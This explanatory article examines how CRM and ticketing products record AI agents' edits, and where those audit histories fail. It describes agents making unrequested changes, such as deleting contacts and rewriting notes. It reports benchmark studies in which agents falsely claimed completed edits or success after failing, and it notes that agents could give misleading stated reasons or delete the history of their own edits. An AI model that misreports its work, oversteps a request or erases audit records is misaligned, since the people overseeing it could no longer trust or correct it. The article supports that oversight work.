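| Custom Agent (in beta) | An agent the company built in HubSpot | The agent's name, with a link, and the person who created it |
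| HubSpot AI | AI features inside other HubSpot tools, such as suggestions for cleaning up data | None listed |

A manager who sees "Custom Agent" next to a new close date knows that nobody typed the date. But the person named beside the agent is its creator, who may have had nothing to do with the change. If a colleague in IT built Deal Assistant in March and Ruth ran it in December, the entry would show the name of the colleague, who could explain how the agent works but wouldn't know which deals Ruth had asked it to postpone.

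HubSpot gives changes by a connected app the general label "Integration", which would presumably cover many agents that connect from outside HubSpot. An agent that operates the screen through Ruth's login is harder to spot. HubSpot would probably label its edits "CRM UI", the same as Ruth's own, because the clicks would reach HubSpot the same way.

### Unreadable names in ServiceNow

In ServiceNow, the administrator chooses which identity an agent runs under. Victor Chen, who works for the company, explains the two options. By default, an agent runs as a "dynamic user", which gives it the permissions of whoever invoked it. It can instead run as an "AI user", a separate account with its own permissions, which is useful when the agent needs permissions that the person invoking it doesn't have.

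In *How to find AI agent updated history*, a post on ServiceNow's forum, divyanshupa describes an agent that a customer built to update employees' medical policies, part of the company's HR benefits. The agent changed the right field, but the history gave the editor as a long code, which the customer searched for and couldn't find anywhere. The code was also different each time the agent ran, so two edits by the same agent looked like the work of two editors.

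If an employee's medical cover changed without their knowledge, HR would want to know whether a person had changed it. HR couldn't tell from the code, and they couldn't use it to find the agent's other edits, because those would have different codes. Someone on the forum suggested searching the audit table for the agent's user account, but that works only if the agent keeps the same account from one run to the next.

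Other customers have had similar trouble with work notes, the internal comments on a ticket. In *Ai agent studio*, garimakharb found a key where an HR agent's name should have been. In *Why Are AI‑Generated Work Notes Showing Null as the User?* (2026), the username had changed from "AI" to "null", a programmer's term for an empty value. These forum posts from a few customers don't show how common the problem is, and some cases may come from setup mistakes.

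In February 2026, a ServiceNow customer made the opposite complaint. An older chat feature had signed ticket updates with the user's name. After ServiceNow told the customer to switch to an AI agent, the activity log showed "AI" as the author of comments that users had added, and the customer wanted the users' names back (*Now Assist AI Agent updates to Incident shows AI did it*, 2026). That makes sense for a comment, because if an employee tells the agent to add "the printer is still jamming" to a ticket, the technician needs to know which employee has the printer.

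The replies on the forum said that the agent writes under a system AI identity, which is a little surprising given the default Chen describes. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* also says that an agent updates records on behalf of the user who triggered it. It seems that the identity that determines an agent's permissions can differ from the name recorded on its edits. An administrator should therefore check the history of a test edit by the agent before relying on either setting.

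### Salesforce agents

In Salesforce, the named editor depends on how a company deploys the agent. Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building agents, includes "employee agents" that help staff. According to *Employee Agents*, a Salesforce page for administrators, they act while logged in as the user who prompted them. Salesforce's training material, *Get started with Agentforce for employees*, explains that two people using the same agent each see only the data their own role permits.

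An agent that answers customers on a public website runs as a dedicated agent user that the administrator sets up, because the customers have no Salesforce login. An agent outside Salesforce can connect either with a user's authorisation or through a service account.

| How the agent works | Editor a reader should expect |
|---|---|
| Employee agent in Agentforce | The employee who prompted it |
| Customer-facing agent in Agentforce | The agent user |
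| Outside agent that an employee has authorised | The employee |
| Outside program with an integration login | The service account |

Salesforce's history tables have one column for the editor, so none of these arrangements records both the agent and the person in an entry. If Ruth used an employee agent for her 40 deals, her name would appear on the entries for its edits as well as on the entry for a deal she had postponed by hand that morning.

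The company would need the agent trace to separate the two. Salesforce can store what the user typed, which agent handled it, what the agent replied and which programs ran in the background. *Agent Platform Tracing* (Scott, 2026) explains how an administrator turns on the recording of background programs. Like field history tracking, this recording covers only what happens after it is turned on.

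### Whose name should be on the edit

Mike Cannon-Brookes, Atlassian's chief executive, thinks a person should always be accountable for an agent's work. In *‘The accountability is with Mike’* (Ang, 2026), he says that if he asks ChatGPT to change something, he is the one who changed it, using ChatGPT. He objects to software that credits an edit to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because in his view a person made the edit.

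There are good reasons to name the user rather than the agent. A company can ask Ruth what she meant, train her or take away her access, but blaming the agent achieves little. Nobody expects a history to credit the spreadsheet program that calculated a new price. In the Jira test, the user had also seen the proposed number and clicked "Accept", so the decision was largely theirs.

But approving an edit doesn't always mean having checked it. Checking that 5 should become 3 takes a second, but checking 70 changes on 42 records takes much longer, and people will often approve them without checking. According to Dotson, Rovo can now work for hours on a task, and the user reviews the plan beforehand and the result at the end. If Ruth had approved a plan to reassign 40 deals and postpone 25 of them, she would have agreed to 65 changes without knowing about the other five. Glean's *Agent identity*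 similarly argues that when an agent borrows a login, the audit trail credits all the work to a person who never read it. Glean sells separate identities for agents, so it has an interest in the argument, but the running example shows that the problem is real.

Ruth may well be responsible for the five changes anyway, because she chose to use an agent and could have checked its work. But it is still inaccurate to record that she deleted two contacts. A colleague who wants to know why they are gone would ask her, and she might truthfully say that she never touched them.

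Recording an agent's edits under the user's name can even make it easier to blame the AI for a person's change. Suppose a salesperson inflates the amount on a deal to meet a target and later blames the agent. The history can't disprove this if the company's agents edit under their users' names. If the agents edit under their own names, an entry with only the salesperson's name is good evidence that the salesperson made the change by hand, unless an agent was operating the screen through the salesperson's login.

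Separate names also have drawbacks. In the discussion that Zimmerman started, one participant worried that administrators of large companies would have to manage permissions for hundreds of agents as well as people. The Atlassian employee replied that companies already manage service accounts for other software in the same way. That is true, but a company may soon have many more agents than it ever had service accounts.

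An agent with its own account may also have wider permissions than the person using it. Someone who can't edit a field could then get the agent to edit it for them, and an entry with only the agent's name wouldn't show who had asked.

Most of these problems go away if the entry names both the agent and the person. The agent could still borrow the user's permissions, as the Jira customer suggested, so naming it wouldn't require a separate set of access rights. ServiceNow's role masking can narrow those permissions by limiting the agent to roles that the user has and that are on an approved list. Cannon-Brookes's description of such an edit, "ChatGPT on behalf of Mike", contains both names, and he told Ang that people must be able to see "who did what when". His argument is a good reason to include Mike in the entry, but not to leave out ChatGPT.

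Histories should still be more precise than they usually are about what "on behalf of" means. Mattermost's *Multiplayer Tool Calling*, which describes agents in a workplace chat program, distinguishes the initiator, who triggered the agent; the approver, who may accept or reject an action; and the executor, the identity the software uses to carry it out. In Mattermost, the approver is always the initiator, and the executor uses the initiator's identity, so all three roles lead back to one person. In another system, Ruth might start the task, her assistant might click "Accept", and the agent might work through an IT department account. An entry that recorded who approved the edit, or that nobody did, would be more useful than one that implied Ruth's approval by naming her.

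### The missing reason

Knowing that Deal Assistant deleted a contact on Ruth's behalf doesn't explain why. The drug-factory rules that call for a documented reason don't cover ordinary sales and support records, and the history entries in common products have no place to record a reason.

In an example from *Logging What AI Agents Do in Salesforce* (Pingili, 2026), an AI agent closes a support case after reading a customer's reply that sounds as if the problem has gone away. A week later the customer calls, annoyed, because the problem was never solved. The field history shows that "Integration User" changed the status from "Open" to "Closed" at 3:37 pm the previous Tuesday. This record is correct, but it doesn't help the employee who takes the call.

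Pingili points out that Salesforce's logs were adequate when the editors were people and automation rules. One could ask a colleague why they had closed the case, or read the rule that had closed it. The agent's decision came from a language model's response to a particular conversation, and unless the company saved that response, there is nothing to read. Asking the agent a week later is a poor substitute, because it would compose a new explanation from whatever information it could still see.

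Pingili proposes making the agent give a reason each time it acts. To close a case, the model normally sends the company's code a request with the case's ID and the new status. Pingili adds a third required part, in which the model has to write why the change is appropriate. The process then works like this:

1. A customer's reply arrives, and the company's code collects the recent messages on the case.
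2. The model reads them and sends back the case ID, the status "Closed" and a reason.
3. The code checks that the reason is there. If it is missing, the code rejects the request and asks the model to try again.
4. The code closes the case and adds a row to a log, which appears on the case's page.

If the agent then emails the customer, the email gets its own row with its own reason. A row for the closed case might look like this (the values are constructed):

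| Part of the row | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Update record | The company's code |
| Inputs | Case 00418, new status "Closed" | The model's request |
| Context | The last four messages on the case | The company's code |
| Reason | The customer's last message says the problem is solved | The model |
| Confidence | 0.92 | The model |
| Result | Success | The company's code |

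The log can also record the user whose action triggered the agent, whereas the field history names the service account instead. Pingili suggests that a company could use the confidence scores to find doubtful cases, for example by listing every case the agent closed with a score below 0.7. This would catch only the mistakes that had low scores, and the score in the example might well have been high.

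#### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Pingili calls the text in the reason field the agent's "stated rationale". The word "stated" is apt because the model writes a sentence that fits the action but may not describe what led to it. For example, an agent might close a doubtful case partly because its instructions were to keep the number of open cases low, but write that the customer seemed satisfied. An employee reading the log would conclude that the agent had misread one message, and would never look at the instructions.

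This is more likely because the reason comes after the new status in Pingili's example request. A language model writes its output from beginning to end, so it would normally write "Closed" first and then a reason to justify that choice. A company could put the reason first, which takes no extra work and might lead to better decisions, but the model could still have chosen to close the case before it wrote anything.

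Requiring a reason for an edit also means the agent must give one even when it has no good reason. An agent that rewrote three deal descriptions for no particular purpose could still enter "improved clarity" in the field.

However, the employee on the phone mostly needs to know whether closing the case was justified. For that, the employee has to be able to check the stated reason, even if it isn't the true cause of the agent's decision. Pingili's sample reason quotes the customer as writing "Thanks, that solved it, you can close this out." The employee can look for those words in the case. If the customer wrote them, closing the case was reasonable. If the customer wrote "that solved the login problem, but my invoice is still wrong", the agent ignored half the message. If there is no such message, the agent made it up. The saved context helps because it shows which messages the agent had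 when it acted, and the company's code saved it without relying on the model's account.

A reason is therefore more useful if it refers to something outside the agent. For the two contacts in the running example, "duplicate: same surname and same company" would be a good reason, because Ruth could see at once that the agent hadn't considered that they might be father and son. "Removed duplicate contact" would be nearly useless. A company can change the description of the reason field to require the model to quote the message or name the values it relied on. When a user requested the change, the company could require the model to quote the part of the request that called for it. The agent would have trouble finding such a passage for the three rewritten descriptions.

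A reason that passes this check is enough to defend or reverse one edit, but it may not be enough to fix the agent. Suppose the agent wrongly closes 40 cases in a month and each time quotes a real but ambiguous message as its reason. The company could rewrite its instructions about ambiguous messages and find that nothing improves, because the agent was responding to a different instruction, to keep the number of open cases low. To discover this, someone would have to remove that instruction, rerun the agent on the same 40 conversations and count how many cases it still closed.

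## What limited and shortened histories lose

A history entry without a reason still shows that something changed. But many changes leave no entry at all, and some entries lack the values a reader would need. Each product has its own limits:

| Product | Fields it can track | What a reader can get |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 20 per object, or 6 for events and tasks | 18 months on the record page, up to 24 through the API |
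| Salesforce with Field Audit Trail | 200 per object | Everything until someone deletes it, but only programs can read the archive |
| HubSpot | All | The last 45 changes to a contact property, or the last 20 for deals, companies and tickets |
| Dynamics 365 | Most, once an administrator turns them on | Everything by default, but only about 5,000 characters of a long value |
| ServiceNow | All in an audited table, unless an administrator excludes some | Everything, but the record's history displays only 250 entries |
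| Jira | All | No published cap on entries, but some searches cover only the most recent ones |

### Fields that nobody chose

Salesforce's limit of 20 fields applies to each object separately, so it can track up to 20 fields on deals and another 20 on contacts. Accounts for businesses and for individual customers share one limit. For events and tasks, which hold a salesperson's appointments and to-dos, the limit is only six.

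If a deal has 60 fields and the history can track only 20, changes to at least 40 fields are missing from the history. To track a 21st field, the administrator has to stop tracking one of the others, and later changes to that field won't appear in the history.

Field Audit Trail raises the limit to 200 fields, which is enough for most deals, but someone still has to choose the fields in advance. Older guides give the paid limit as 60.

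Administrators can't track some fields at all, including formula fields and fields that hold AI predictions. The lack of a formula field's history rarely matters, because a reader can usually recalculate an old result if the history covers the values that went into it. The lack of a prediction's history is more serious. Suppose a salesperson gave up on a customer in May because the CRM predicted that the customer would leave. If the prediction has changed since then, the field history can't show what the salesperson saw.

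### Values that are missing or cut short

Salesforce's entries for long text, such as a deal's description, leave out both values. The cut-off is 255 characters.

Salesforce lists long text among the field types that its paid product, Field Audit Trail, can't track. Even a company that pays for it couldn't read the departing salesperson's notes as they were before the agent rewrote them.

Dynamics 365 keeps much more of a long text. It stores its records in Dataverse, a Microsoft database whose audit log limits large values to 5 KB, or about 5,000 characters, according to Microsoft's *Manage Dataverse auditing*. The system marks a shortened value with three dots at the end.

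A limit of 5,000 characters is enough for most deal descriptions, but it can hide a change near the end of a long email. If an agent removed a sentence about a discount from the last paragraph of a 7,000-character email, the log would show the same first 5,000 characters and three dots for both the old and new values. The reader would know that the text had changed but wouldn't see any difference.

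An old entry can also start to show a different value. For fields with a list of choices, Dynamics 365 normally shows each choice's current name, even in old entries. In Microsoft's example, a user picks "red", someone later renames that choice "pink", and the old entry then shows "pink". If a company renamed the deal stage "Verbal agreement" to "Contract sent", old entries would suggest that customers had received contracts when they had only agreed by phone. An administrator can have the system store the original names, but they appear only in the summary for administrators, and the record's own history still shows the new ones.

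### Entries that expire

If the agent in the running example did its work on 1 December 2026, Salesforce's record pages will show the history of its edits until about June 2028. A program can fetch that history for roughly another six months, but Salesforce guarantees only 18 months of history to customers who joined after 1 June 2011, according to a help note that CaliberMind's *Field History Limitations* reproduces. Older entries may be incomplete, and Salesforce can delete them at any time.

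Eighteen months of history is enough for routine checks of an agent's work, because a manager who hasn't looked by then probably never will. It can be too little when a mistake takes years to matter. For example, a customer with a three-year contract might not mention a promised discount until the renewal.

With Field Audit Trail, Salesforce keeps entries until someone deletes them, but people need a program to read the archive. Own, Salesforce's backup subsidiary, says customers with the archive can also shorten the history on the record page to as little as one month. Ruth could therefore see less on the page after her company bought the product than before, and need a programmer's help to see the rest.

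Dynamics 365 keeps entries forever unless an administrator chooses a shorter period. Each entry keeps the retention period that applied when the system wrote it. If a company learns after an incident that its entries expire after 30 days and changes the setting to 90, the existing entries will still expire after 30 days unless the administrator also applies the new policy to them.

HubSpot limits how many changes it saves, not how long it keeps them. For each property, it saves up to 45 changes on a contact and up to 20 on a deal, company or ticket, including changes that programs make through its API. Once a property reaches the limit, each new change replaces the oldest saved one.

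People rarely reach these limits. A salesperson who moved a deal's close date once a month would take more than a year and a half to make 20 changes. An agent that updated the deal's "next step" once an hour would make 20 changes in two and a half working days, and the last text a person had written would then be gone. An agent stuck in a loop could do the same in a minute. Someone could also deliberately remove an embarrassing old value from the history by saving 20 new ones.

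HubSpot tracks every field, but its limit is a bigger problem for checking agents than Salesforce's 18-month limit, because the more an agent edits, the less of the earlier history survives. HubSpot has a separate tool for restoring changes made in the last 14 days, which is useful if someone notices a bad batch of edits quickly.

### Entries that people don't see

Other limits hide entries without deleting them. By default, ServiceNow displays at most 250 entries in a record's history, according to its *Change the number of history entries*. The same setting limits the activity stream, the running list of comments and changes on a ticket, according to *Limit the number of activity stream entries*. An administrator can raise the number, and the hidden entries stay in the audit table. But with the default limit, if an agent has made 300 small updates to a ticket, a technician who opens it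 won't see its whole history.

In Jira, the limits mostly affect programs and searches. Atlassian's *Work item field limits in Jira Cloud* lists caps on comments, attachments and, since November 2026, the total size of a ticket, but none on history entries. However, Atlassian's *Change Notice* announced that from April 2017 Jira would return only the 100 most recent items of a change history. In *Changlog history records are limited to 40 records only with Jira Search*, forum user AppFlow (2025) reported getting only 40 entries per ticket when a program searched for tickets and asked for their histories in the same request. According to a reply, the program has to fetch the rest with separate requests.

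A company that writes its own tool for checking agents could easily overlook this. The tool would work correctly on tickets with few changes but miss the older changes on tickets with many, which are the ones where an agent has done the most.

Searches can have the same problem. In the version of Jira that companies run on their own servers, the search index covers only the latest 100 changes to each ticket, according to Atlassian's *Safeguards in Jira DC index*. A search for tickets that Karen Holt reassigned on 1 December could therefore miss a ticket that an agent had updated more than 100 times since then. The ticket's history would still contain the reassignment, but the search results would give nobody a reason to check it.

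### Deleted records

When Salesforce deletes a record and its history, it doesn't write an entry for the deletion, which is a problem for both people and monitoring software. Netwrix sells a tool that checks whether each change in Salesforce had approval. For some kinds of record, the tool looks for new history entries every hour, so Netwrix warns customers that the tool doesn't log deletions.

History that Salesforce has already copied to the paid archive survives the deletion, but it would rarely help with a contact that an agent deleted last week, because by default Salesforce archives entries only after 18 months. The archive might have the contact's phone number from 2024 but nothing from this autumn.

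The recycle bin is more useful, for as long as it lasts. Salesforce's *Restoring Deleted Records* gives a limit of 15 days, after which Salesforce deletes the record permanently. HubSpot's *Restore deleted records* allows 90 days. In Dynamics 365, Microsoft lets an administrator choose between 1 and 30 days, but the bin holds only records that someone deleted after the administrator had turned it on. If the agent deleted the two contacts on 1 December 2026, Ruth would have this long to get them back:

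| Product | Time limit | Last chance |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | 15 days | 16 December 2026 |
| HubSpot | 90 days | 1 March 2027 |
| Dynamics 365 | Up to 30 days, if an administrator turned the bin on | 31 December 2026 at the latest |

The new owner of the deals might not try to call either contact until January, especially since the agent has postponed many of the close dates. By then, it would be too late to restore the contacts in Salesforce or Dynamics 365. HubSpot would still allow it, but Ruth would probably have to ask an administrator, because restoring records there requires permission to add and edit users.

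A restored contact may also be incomplete. In HubSpot, it regains its emails and calls but not its place on contact lists, and it doesn't rejoin automated workflows, according to HubSpot's *Understand restorable and permanent contact deletions*. HubSpot also won't restore a contact if an active one has the same email address, which could easily happen after an agent has removed supposed duplicates. If the agent deleted the father's contact and added his address to the son's, someone would have to remove the address from the son's contact before restoring the father's.

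Merging two contacts in Salesforce can do more lasting damage than deleting one. A merge moves the related records, such as support cases, to the contact that remains. Salesforce can restore the other contact from the recycle bin, but it can't move those records back. If the agent had merged the father and son, somebody would have to sort their cases by hand.

Dynamics 365 handles deletions better if auditing was on. Its audit log includes them, and Microsoft says in its training material that a company can use the log to work out what a deleted record contained. Ruth could then identify the two contacts even after the bin had emptied.

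### Gaps caused by permissions

The system was working as designed when it left out the history entry in the earlier review date example. Salesforce's *Entity and Field Considerations in Triggers* documents the same gap for any rule that changes something the user who triggered it can't edit.

In *Flow in System Mode*, a post on Salesforce's community site, a customer describes a gap in field history that they call an "Audit Hole." The customer had followed the usual security advice to give people no more access than they need, and used automation to make the changes those people couldn't make themselves. The changes went through, and the records showed the right person as the last to modify them, but the field history stayed blank. To get an entry, the customer would have had to give those people permission to edit the records, which would also have let them see sensitive record names elsewhere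 in the system.

The customer wants Salesforce to record every change it allows, whatever the user's permissions. That seems right, particularly for agents, because a careful company will restrict their logins.

Salesforce already comes closer to this for events and tasks, where it records changes made by automation but hides the entries from users who aren't allowed to see the field. Hiding an entry does much less harm than never recording it, because Ruth can ask a colleague with wider access to look. She can do the same in Dynamics 365, which also hides a record's history from anyone without the right privilege.

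### How a history can cover 93% of changes and miss every unrequested one

If Ruth's company uses Salesforce and tracks only the owner and close date of a deal, the history has old values for 65 of the agent's 70 changes (93%), but not for the other five.

But the missing 7% are the five unrequested changes. The history would be most useful for those, because Ruth doesn't know they happened. She already knows roughly what the other 65 should look like.

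A bigger task would make the percentage look even better. If the agent reassigned 400 deals, postponed 250 of them and made the same five unrequested changes, the history would include 650 of the 655 changes, or 99%, but still none of the five unrequested ones.

The gap arises because administrators track the fields that matter in daily work, and managers ask agents to change many of the same fields. The field history therefore tends to cover the changes that managers requested.

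Some unrequested changes do fall in tracked fields. If the agent postponed a 26th deal that wasn't on Ruth's list, the history would show it. If unrequested changes were spread evenly over a deal's 60 fields, tracking 20 of them would catch about a third. But tidying isn't spread evenly, and in the running example it affected only free text and apparent duplicates.

Other settings and products would give Ruth more:

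| What her company uses | Changes with an old value | Unrequested changes with an old value |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, tracking owner and close date | 65 of 70 (93%) | 0 of 5 |
| Salesforce, also tracking the description | 65 of 70 (93%) | 0 of 5, but three descriptions show as edited |
| HubSpot | 68 of 70 (97%) | 3 of 5 |
| Dynamics 365, with everything relevant audited | 70 of 70 (100%) | 5 of 5, if the descriptions are under 5,000 characters |

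In the second row, Ruth is much better off, although neither number has improved. She can see that someone edited three descriptions, and when. She could look for the old text in a backup or the agent trace, or ask the salesperson before he leaves what the notes said. Tracking the description uses up one of the 20 fields, but that is probably worthwhile for a company whose agents edit deals.

For HubSpot, the table assumes that nobody has since changed the descriptions often enough to push the old text out of the history. The table doesn't count the two contacts as having an old value there, but they would stay in the recycle bin until March.

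### Signs that something is missing

An edited description without values and a text that ends in three dots both tell the reader that part of the information is gone. Most of the other losses leave no sign in the history:

| Loss | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Long text in Salesforce | An entry marked as edited, with no values |
| Value over 5 KB in Dynamics 365 | Text ending in three dots |
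| Changes beyond HubSpot's limit | A list that stops at 20 or 45 changes |
| Untracked field | Nothing |
| Renamed choice in Dynamics 365 | A value that looks normal but is wrong |
| Deleted record in Salesforce | Nothing, since the record's page is gone too |
| Permission gap in Salesforce | Nothing in the history |

The silent losses are more dangerous because the reader has no reason to look any further.

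Two simple comparisons can reveal some silent losses. The first is between the time a record was last modified and the time of its latest history entry. If a deal's latest history entry is from 10:42 but the deal was last modified at 10:47, the history is missing a change made at 10:47. That change could have been to an untracked field, or it could be missing because of the permission gap.

But this comparison wouldn't work if the agent had changed the owner and the description in the same save, because both changes would have the same time. An agent can easily do this with Salesforce's update tool. The comparison would also produce many false alarms at a company that tracks only two fields, because people edit the other fields all day. And the next person to save the deal would overwrite the time, removing the clue.

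The second comparison works within a single tracked field. The new value in each entry should match the old value in the next one. Suppose the history of a review date looks like this:

| Time | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December, 10:42 | 4 December 2026 | 12 February 2027 |
| 8 December, 15:20 | 26 February 2027 | 5 March 2027 |

The history shows the date changing to 12 February on 1 December, but the next entry, a week later, lists the old value as 26 February. Something changed the date in between without leaving an entry. A program could look for such breaks in thousands of histories, but it would find a missing entry only if the field had been changed again afterwards. It would therefore miss an agent's unrecorded edit if that was the latest change to the field.

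### The case for keeping less

Companies have several reasons to limit their histories, and some of the reasons are good. They don't all justify losing the same things.

#### Storage

Salesforce doesn't count field history towards a customer's storage limit, so a customer saves no space by tracking 10 fields instead of 20. Salesforce has to pay for the storage, but it offers ten times as many fields and unlimited retention to customers who buy Field Audit Trail, so the limit of 20 fields looks more like a pricing decision than a technical one.

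Microsoft's *Announcing new Dataverse auditing features* explains that audit data now has its own storage and can grow to many terabytes without taking space from the main database, but customers still need to buy enough capacity for it. Microsoft's training material advises customers to think carefully before auditing tables with large or frequent changes.

How much storage a history needs depends heavily on what the agent edits. At 1 KB per entry, the 70 changes in the running example would take up a negligible 70 KB. An agent that rewrote 10,000 long descriptions a day, at 5 KB each for the old and new text, would add 100 MB a day, or about 36 GB a year. A company might reasonably want to limit that, but it should probably first find out why the agent is rewriting so many descriptions.

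#### Speed

Atlassian gives the most detailed argument for using limits to improve speed. Before limiting Jira's search index, it tested a group of eight servers with 240 simultaneous streams of requests. It says that indexing all 50,000 comments on a ticket would make them searchable but take far too long, while indexing none would be very fast but make the search useless. Atlassian chose to index 500 comments and 100 history entries, with the higher limit for comments because people search them more often.

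A very long history can also make a ticket hard to open. Atlassian's *Jira Software guardrails* recommends staying below 20,000 changes per ticket in the self-hosted version. Above that, Atlassian has seen Jira run out of memory when someone opened the History tab. A person is unlikely to make that many changes to one ticket, but an agent that saved a change every minute would reach the limit in two weeks.

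In Salesforce, tracking events and tasks can delay bulk jobs, and Salesforce suggests turning tracking off if that happens. This is a stronger reason to track less, because the delay comes from writing the entries.

Otherwise, speed is mainly a reason to move old entries elsewhere. Salesforce makes this argument for its archive, which keeps current data fast while preserving the older history. Jira similarly keeps entries in its database when they fall outside its index. Atlassian's advice for oversized tickets is less satisfactory. It suggests copying the ticket, because the copy doesn't include the history. People would then work on a ticket that appears to have no earlier history, and would have to know about the original to find the agent's earlier edits.

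#### Readability

Hundreds of automatic updates can make one changed phone number hard to find, which is a reason to hide them by default with a filter. ServiceNow's limit of 250 entries is a reasonable default for a screen because the other entries still exist. Leaving a field untracked also shortens the history, but changes to that field are never recorded, so no filter can show them later.

#### Privacy

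Privacy is a better reason to delete old values, because a history can preserve what a person wanted removed. If a customer asks a company to delete a private phone number and someone clears the field, the history may still hold the number as the old value. If an employee pastes a credit card number into the wrong field, correcting the field leaves the number in the history too.

European data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary. Dynamics 365 lets a user with the right privilege delete a record's entire change history, and Microsoft mentions customers' deletion requests as a use for this. HubSpot offers permanent deletion, which bypasses the recycle bin.

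Old copies can also lack protections added later. If a Salesforce customer starts encrypting phone numbers, Salesforce encrypts the numbers on the accounts and in their live histories, but numbers already in the archive stay unencrypted. The customer has to ask Salesforce to encrypt and archive them again, then delete the unencrypted copies. The longer a company keeps its history, the more old data it has to keep track of when protections change.

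Some vendors prevent users from deleting field history for the sake of accountability. According to Shooter in *Delete history of changes*, users of Access PeopleHR, an HR product, can't delete historical values, even in bulk, because auditors may need to see what a value was at a particular time. This keeps evidence of a salary change, but it would also keep a medical detail entered in the wrong employee's file.

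The privacy argument is strong for phone numbers and notes about a customer's family or health, but weak for a deal's close date, which is rarely personal. Even for personal fields, it doesn't require deleting the old value before anyone could check the agent's work. Where no law requires longer retention, a company could keep old values for, say, 90 days and then delete them, while keeping the record of who changed which field and when. Ruth would have time to notice the rewritten notes, and the departing salesperson's remarks about customers wouldn't stay in the system for years.

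Salesforce's paid archive allows a different retention period for each object, but Dynamics 365 has one period for the whole environment, so a company using it can't keep the history of deals for longer than the history of contacts. Neither product's documentation describes a way to remove old values automatically while keeping the rest of a history entry.

An agent could also use tools for deleting history to remove the record of its own edits. In Salesforce, users with a special permission can delete individual entries, so an agent working under an administrator's login with that permission could do the same. The sample code in Salesforce's *Delete Field History and Field Audit Trail Data* deletes everything recorded for one account on the previous day. Dynamics 365 can log the deletion of audit logs, so a reader could at least find out that some had been deleted. In both products, an agent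 can edit records without permission to delete their history.

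## Histories as evidence the agent does not write

When Deal Assistant finishes with the 40 deals, it sends Ruth Adler a short report. It has moved every deal to the new owner and postponed the 25 close dates on her list. Ruth could take its word for this, or she could compare the report with the field histories. The argument for comparing them has three premises:

1. An agent's report of its work can be wrong.
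2. The record system writes the history, and the agent doesn't.
3. A record that another party writes can therefore contradict the report.

Tests of business agents leave little doubt that agents' reports of their edits can be wrong. An agent's permissions determine whether it can write or change the field history itself. A history can contradict a report much more easily than it can confirm one.

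### Agents that report changes they did not make

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models in simulated companies. The agents worked with simulated versions of ten products, including Salesforce, HubSpot, Zendesk and Jira. Each model attempted each of 41 tasks three times. A gateway between the agent and the products let the agent read data but blocked every change. In most tasks, the gateway also returned a message stating that it had refused the request and changed nothing.

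Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 290 (13%) contained a false claim about an action or a record, and every model made at least one. Typically, the agent attempted a change, received an error and then told a customer or colleague that it had made the change. In one task, the user asked the agent to correct the allergy in a patient's record and tell the clinic that the record was up to date. In 10 of 57 runs, the agent told the clinic the record was up to date after the gateway had rejected the correction. Code flagged the suspicious runs, and a person read each one before counting it.

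Sadon and colleagues point out that a false claim of this kind leaves no wrong record behind. The allergy field still holds its old value, but the clinic believes that someone has corrected it. Anyone who opens the record can see the error, so the current value is often enough to catch it. The history becomes necessary when the current value would be the same whether or not the agent made the edit. If an agent reports that it raised a ticket's priority to high, and the priority is high, only the history can show whether the agent raised it or it was already high.

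In another task, the user asked for the current status of a Zendesk ticket and told the agent to check two Slack channels for updates first. Zendesk listed the ticket as solved, but the researchers had planted messages in both channels saying that someone had reopened it. Sixteen of the 19 models relied on the messages and reported the ticket as open, in 47 of 57 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so even in a run where it noted that Zendesk still showed the ticket as solved. Claude Opus 5.5 didn't rely on the messages in any run, and in one it noted that the ticket's history showed no reopening.

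The history was better evidence than the status alone, because a solved ticket could have been open an hour earlier. It still couldn't rule out that a colleague had decided to reopen the ticket and hadn't yet done so. The models' mistake is therefore fairly understandable, especially since the user had sent them to Slack.

The 13% doesn't estimate how often agents misreport ordinary work, because the researchers built a temptation into every task and blocked every change, giving agents far more refused changes to misreport than they would have on a normal day. The test also can't show how accurately agents describe changes that succeed, which is most of what Ruth wants to know. Era is Eon's own product, so the company has an interest in showing that agents need this kind of testing. Eon doesn't publish the task requests, so outsiders can't easily judge how strong the temptations were.

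*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer service conversations from models of late 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The simulations had no planted messages and no gateway that blocked changes. Software had checked whether each conversation left the company's database in the right state. When the agent failed, it claimed success in 45% of airline cases and 47% of retail cases. In one example, an agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it.

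In telecom support, agents claimed success in only 3% of their failures. This may be because the simulated customer could check the state of things independently of the agent, but one such setting isn't enough to establish the cause. Most conversations in the study succeeded, so agents falsely claimed success in about 6% of all conversations.

Advani also asked other AI models to read the conversations and judge whether the agent had completed the task. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, even when given the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled them. Newer models may be better judges, but someone checking an agent would do better to look at the database than to have a second AI read the conversation.

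None of these results shows that agents lie. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false completion reports, treats these reports as a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did, not as evidence of intentional deception. The mismatch is a problem for Ruth whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

### Errors that the history would repeat

An agent can also report a change accurately and still get it wrong. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tested agents on 420 office tasks in a synthetic company of 75 employees, with requests in Chinese. In one task, an employee back from leave asked the agent to turn off their email auto-reply. The agent found the employee's two email accounts, picked the active one and called the right tool. The setting needed a true-or-false value, but the agent sent the word "False" as text. Software often treats any text that isn't empty as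 true, so the auto-reply stayed on.

The tool returned no error, and the agent reported success, quoting the stored value and the update time as evidence. A field history would probably have made things worse, because it would have shown the change from "True" to "False" that the user expected. Liu and colleagues conclude that only a check of the value's type could reveal the problem. Many commercial products would reject or convert the text, but the case shows that a record from an independent system can still match a false report.

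In another task, the agent had to look up the contracts of three people involved in a fraud investigation and file a ticket naming anyone whose contract expired before 31 December 2025. It retrieved the right dates but treated 29 October as later than 31 December, so it left one person out. The ticket's history would show that the agent created the ticket with exactly the text it reported. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare that text with the contracts.

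Liu and colleagues chose these two cases by hand, but they also sorted the failures of the best-ranked system, which failed 101 of the 420 tasks. Among its database errors, 60% were writes to the wrong record or with the wrong value, and 28% were changes it never made. A missing change is easy to see in a history because the expected entry isn't there. A wrong value looks like a normal entry, so the reader can spot it only by knowing what the value should have been.

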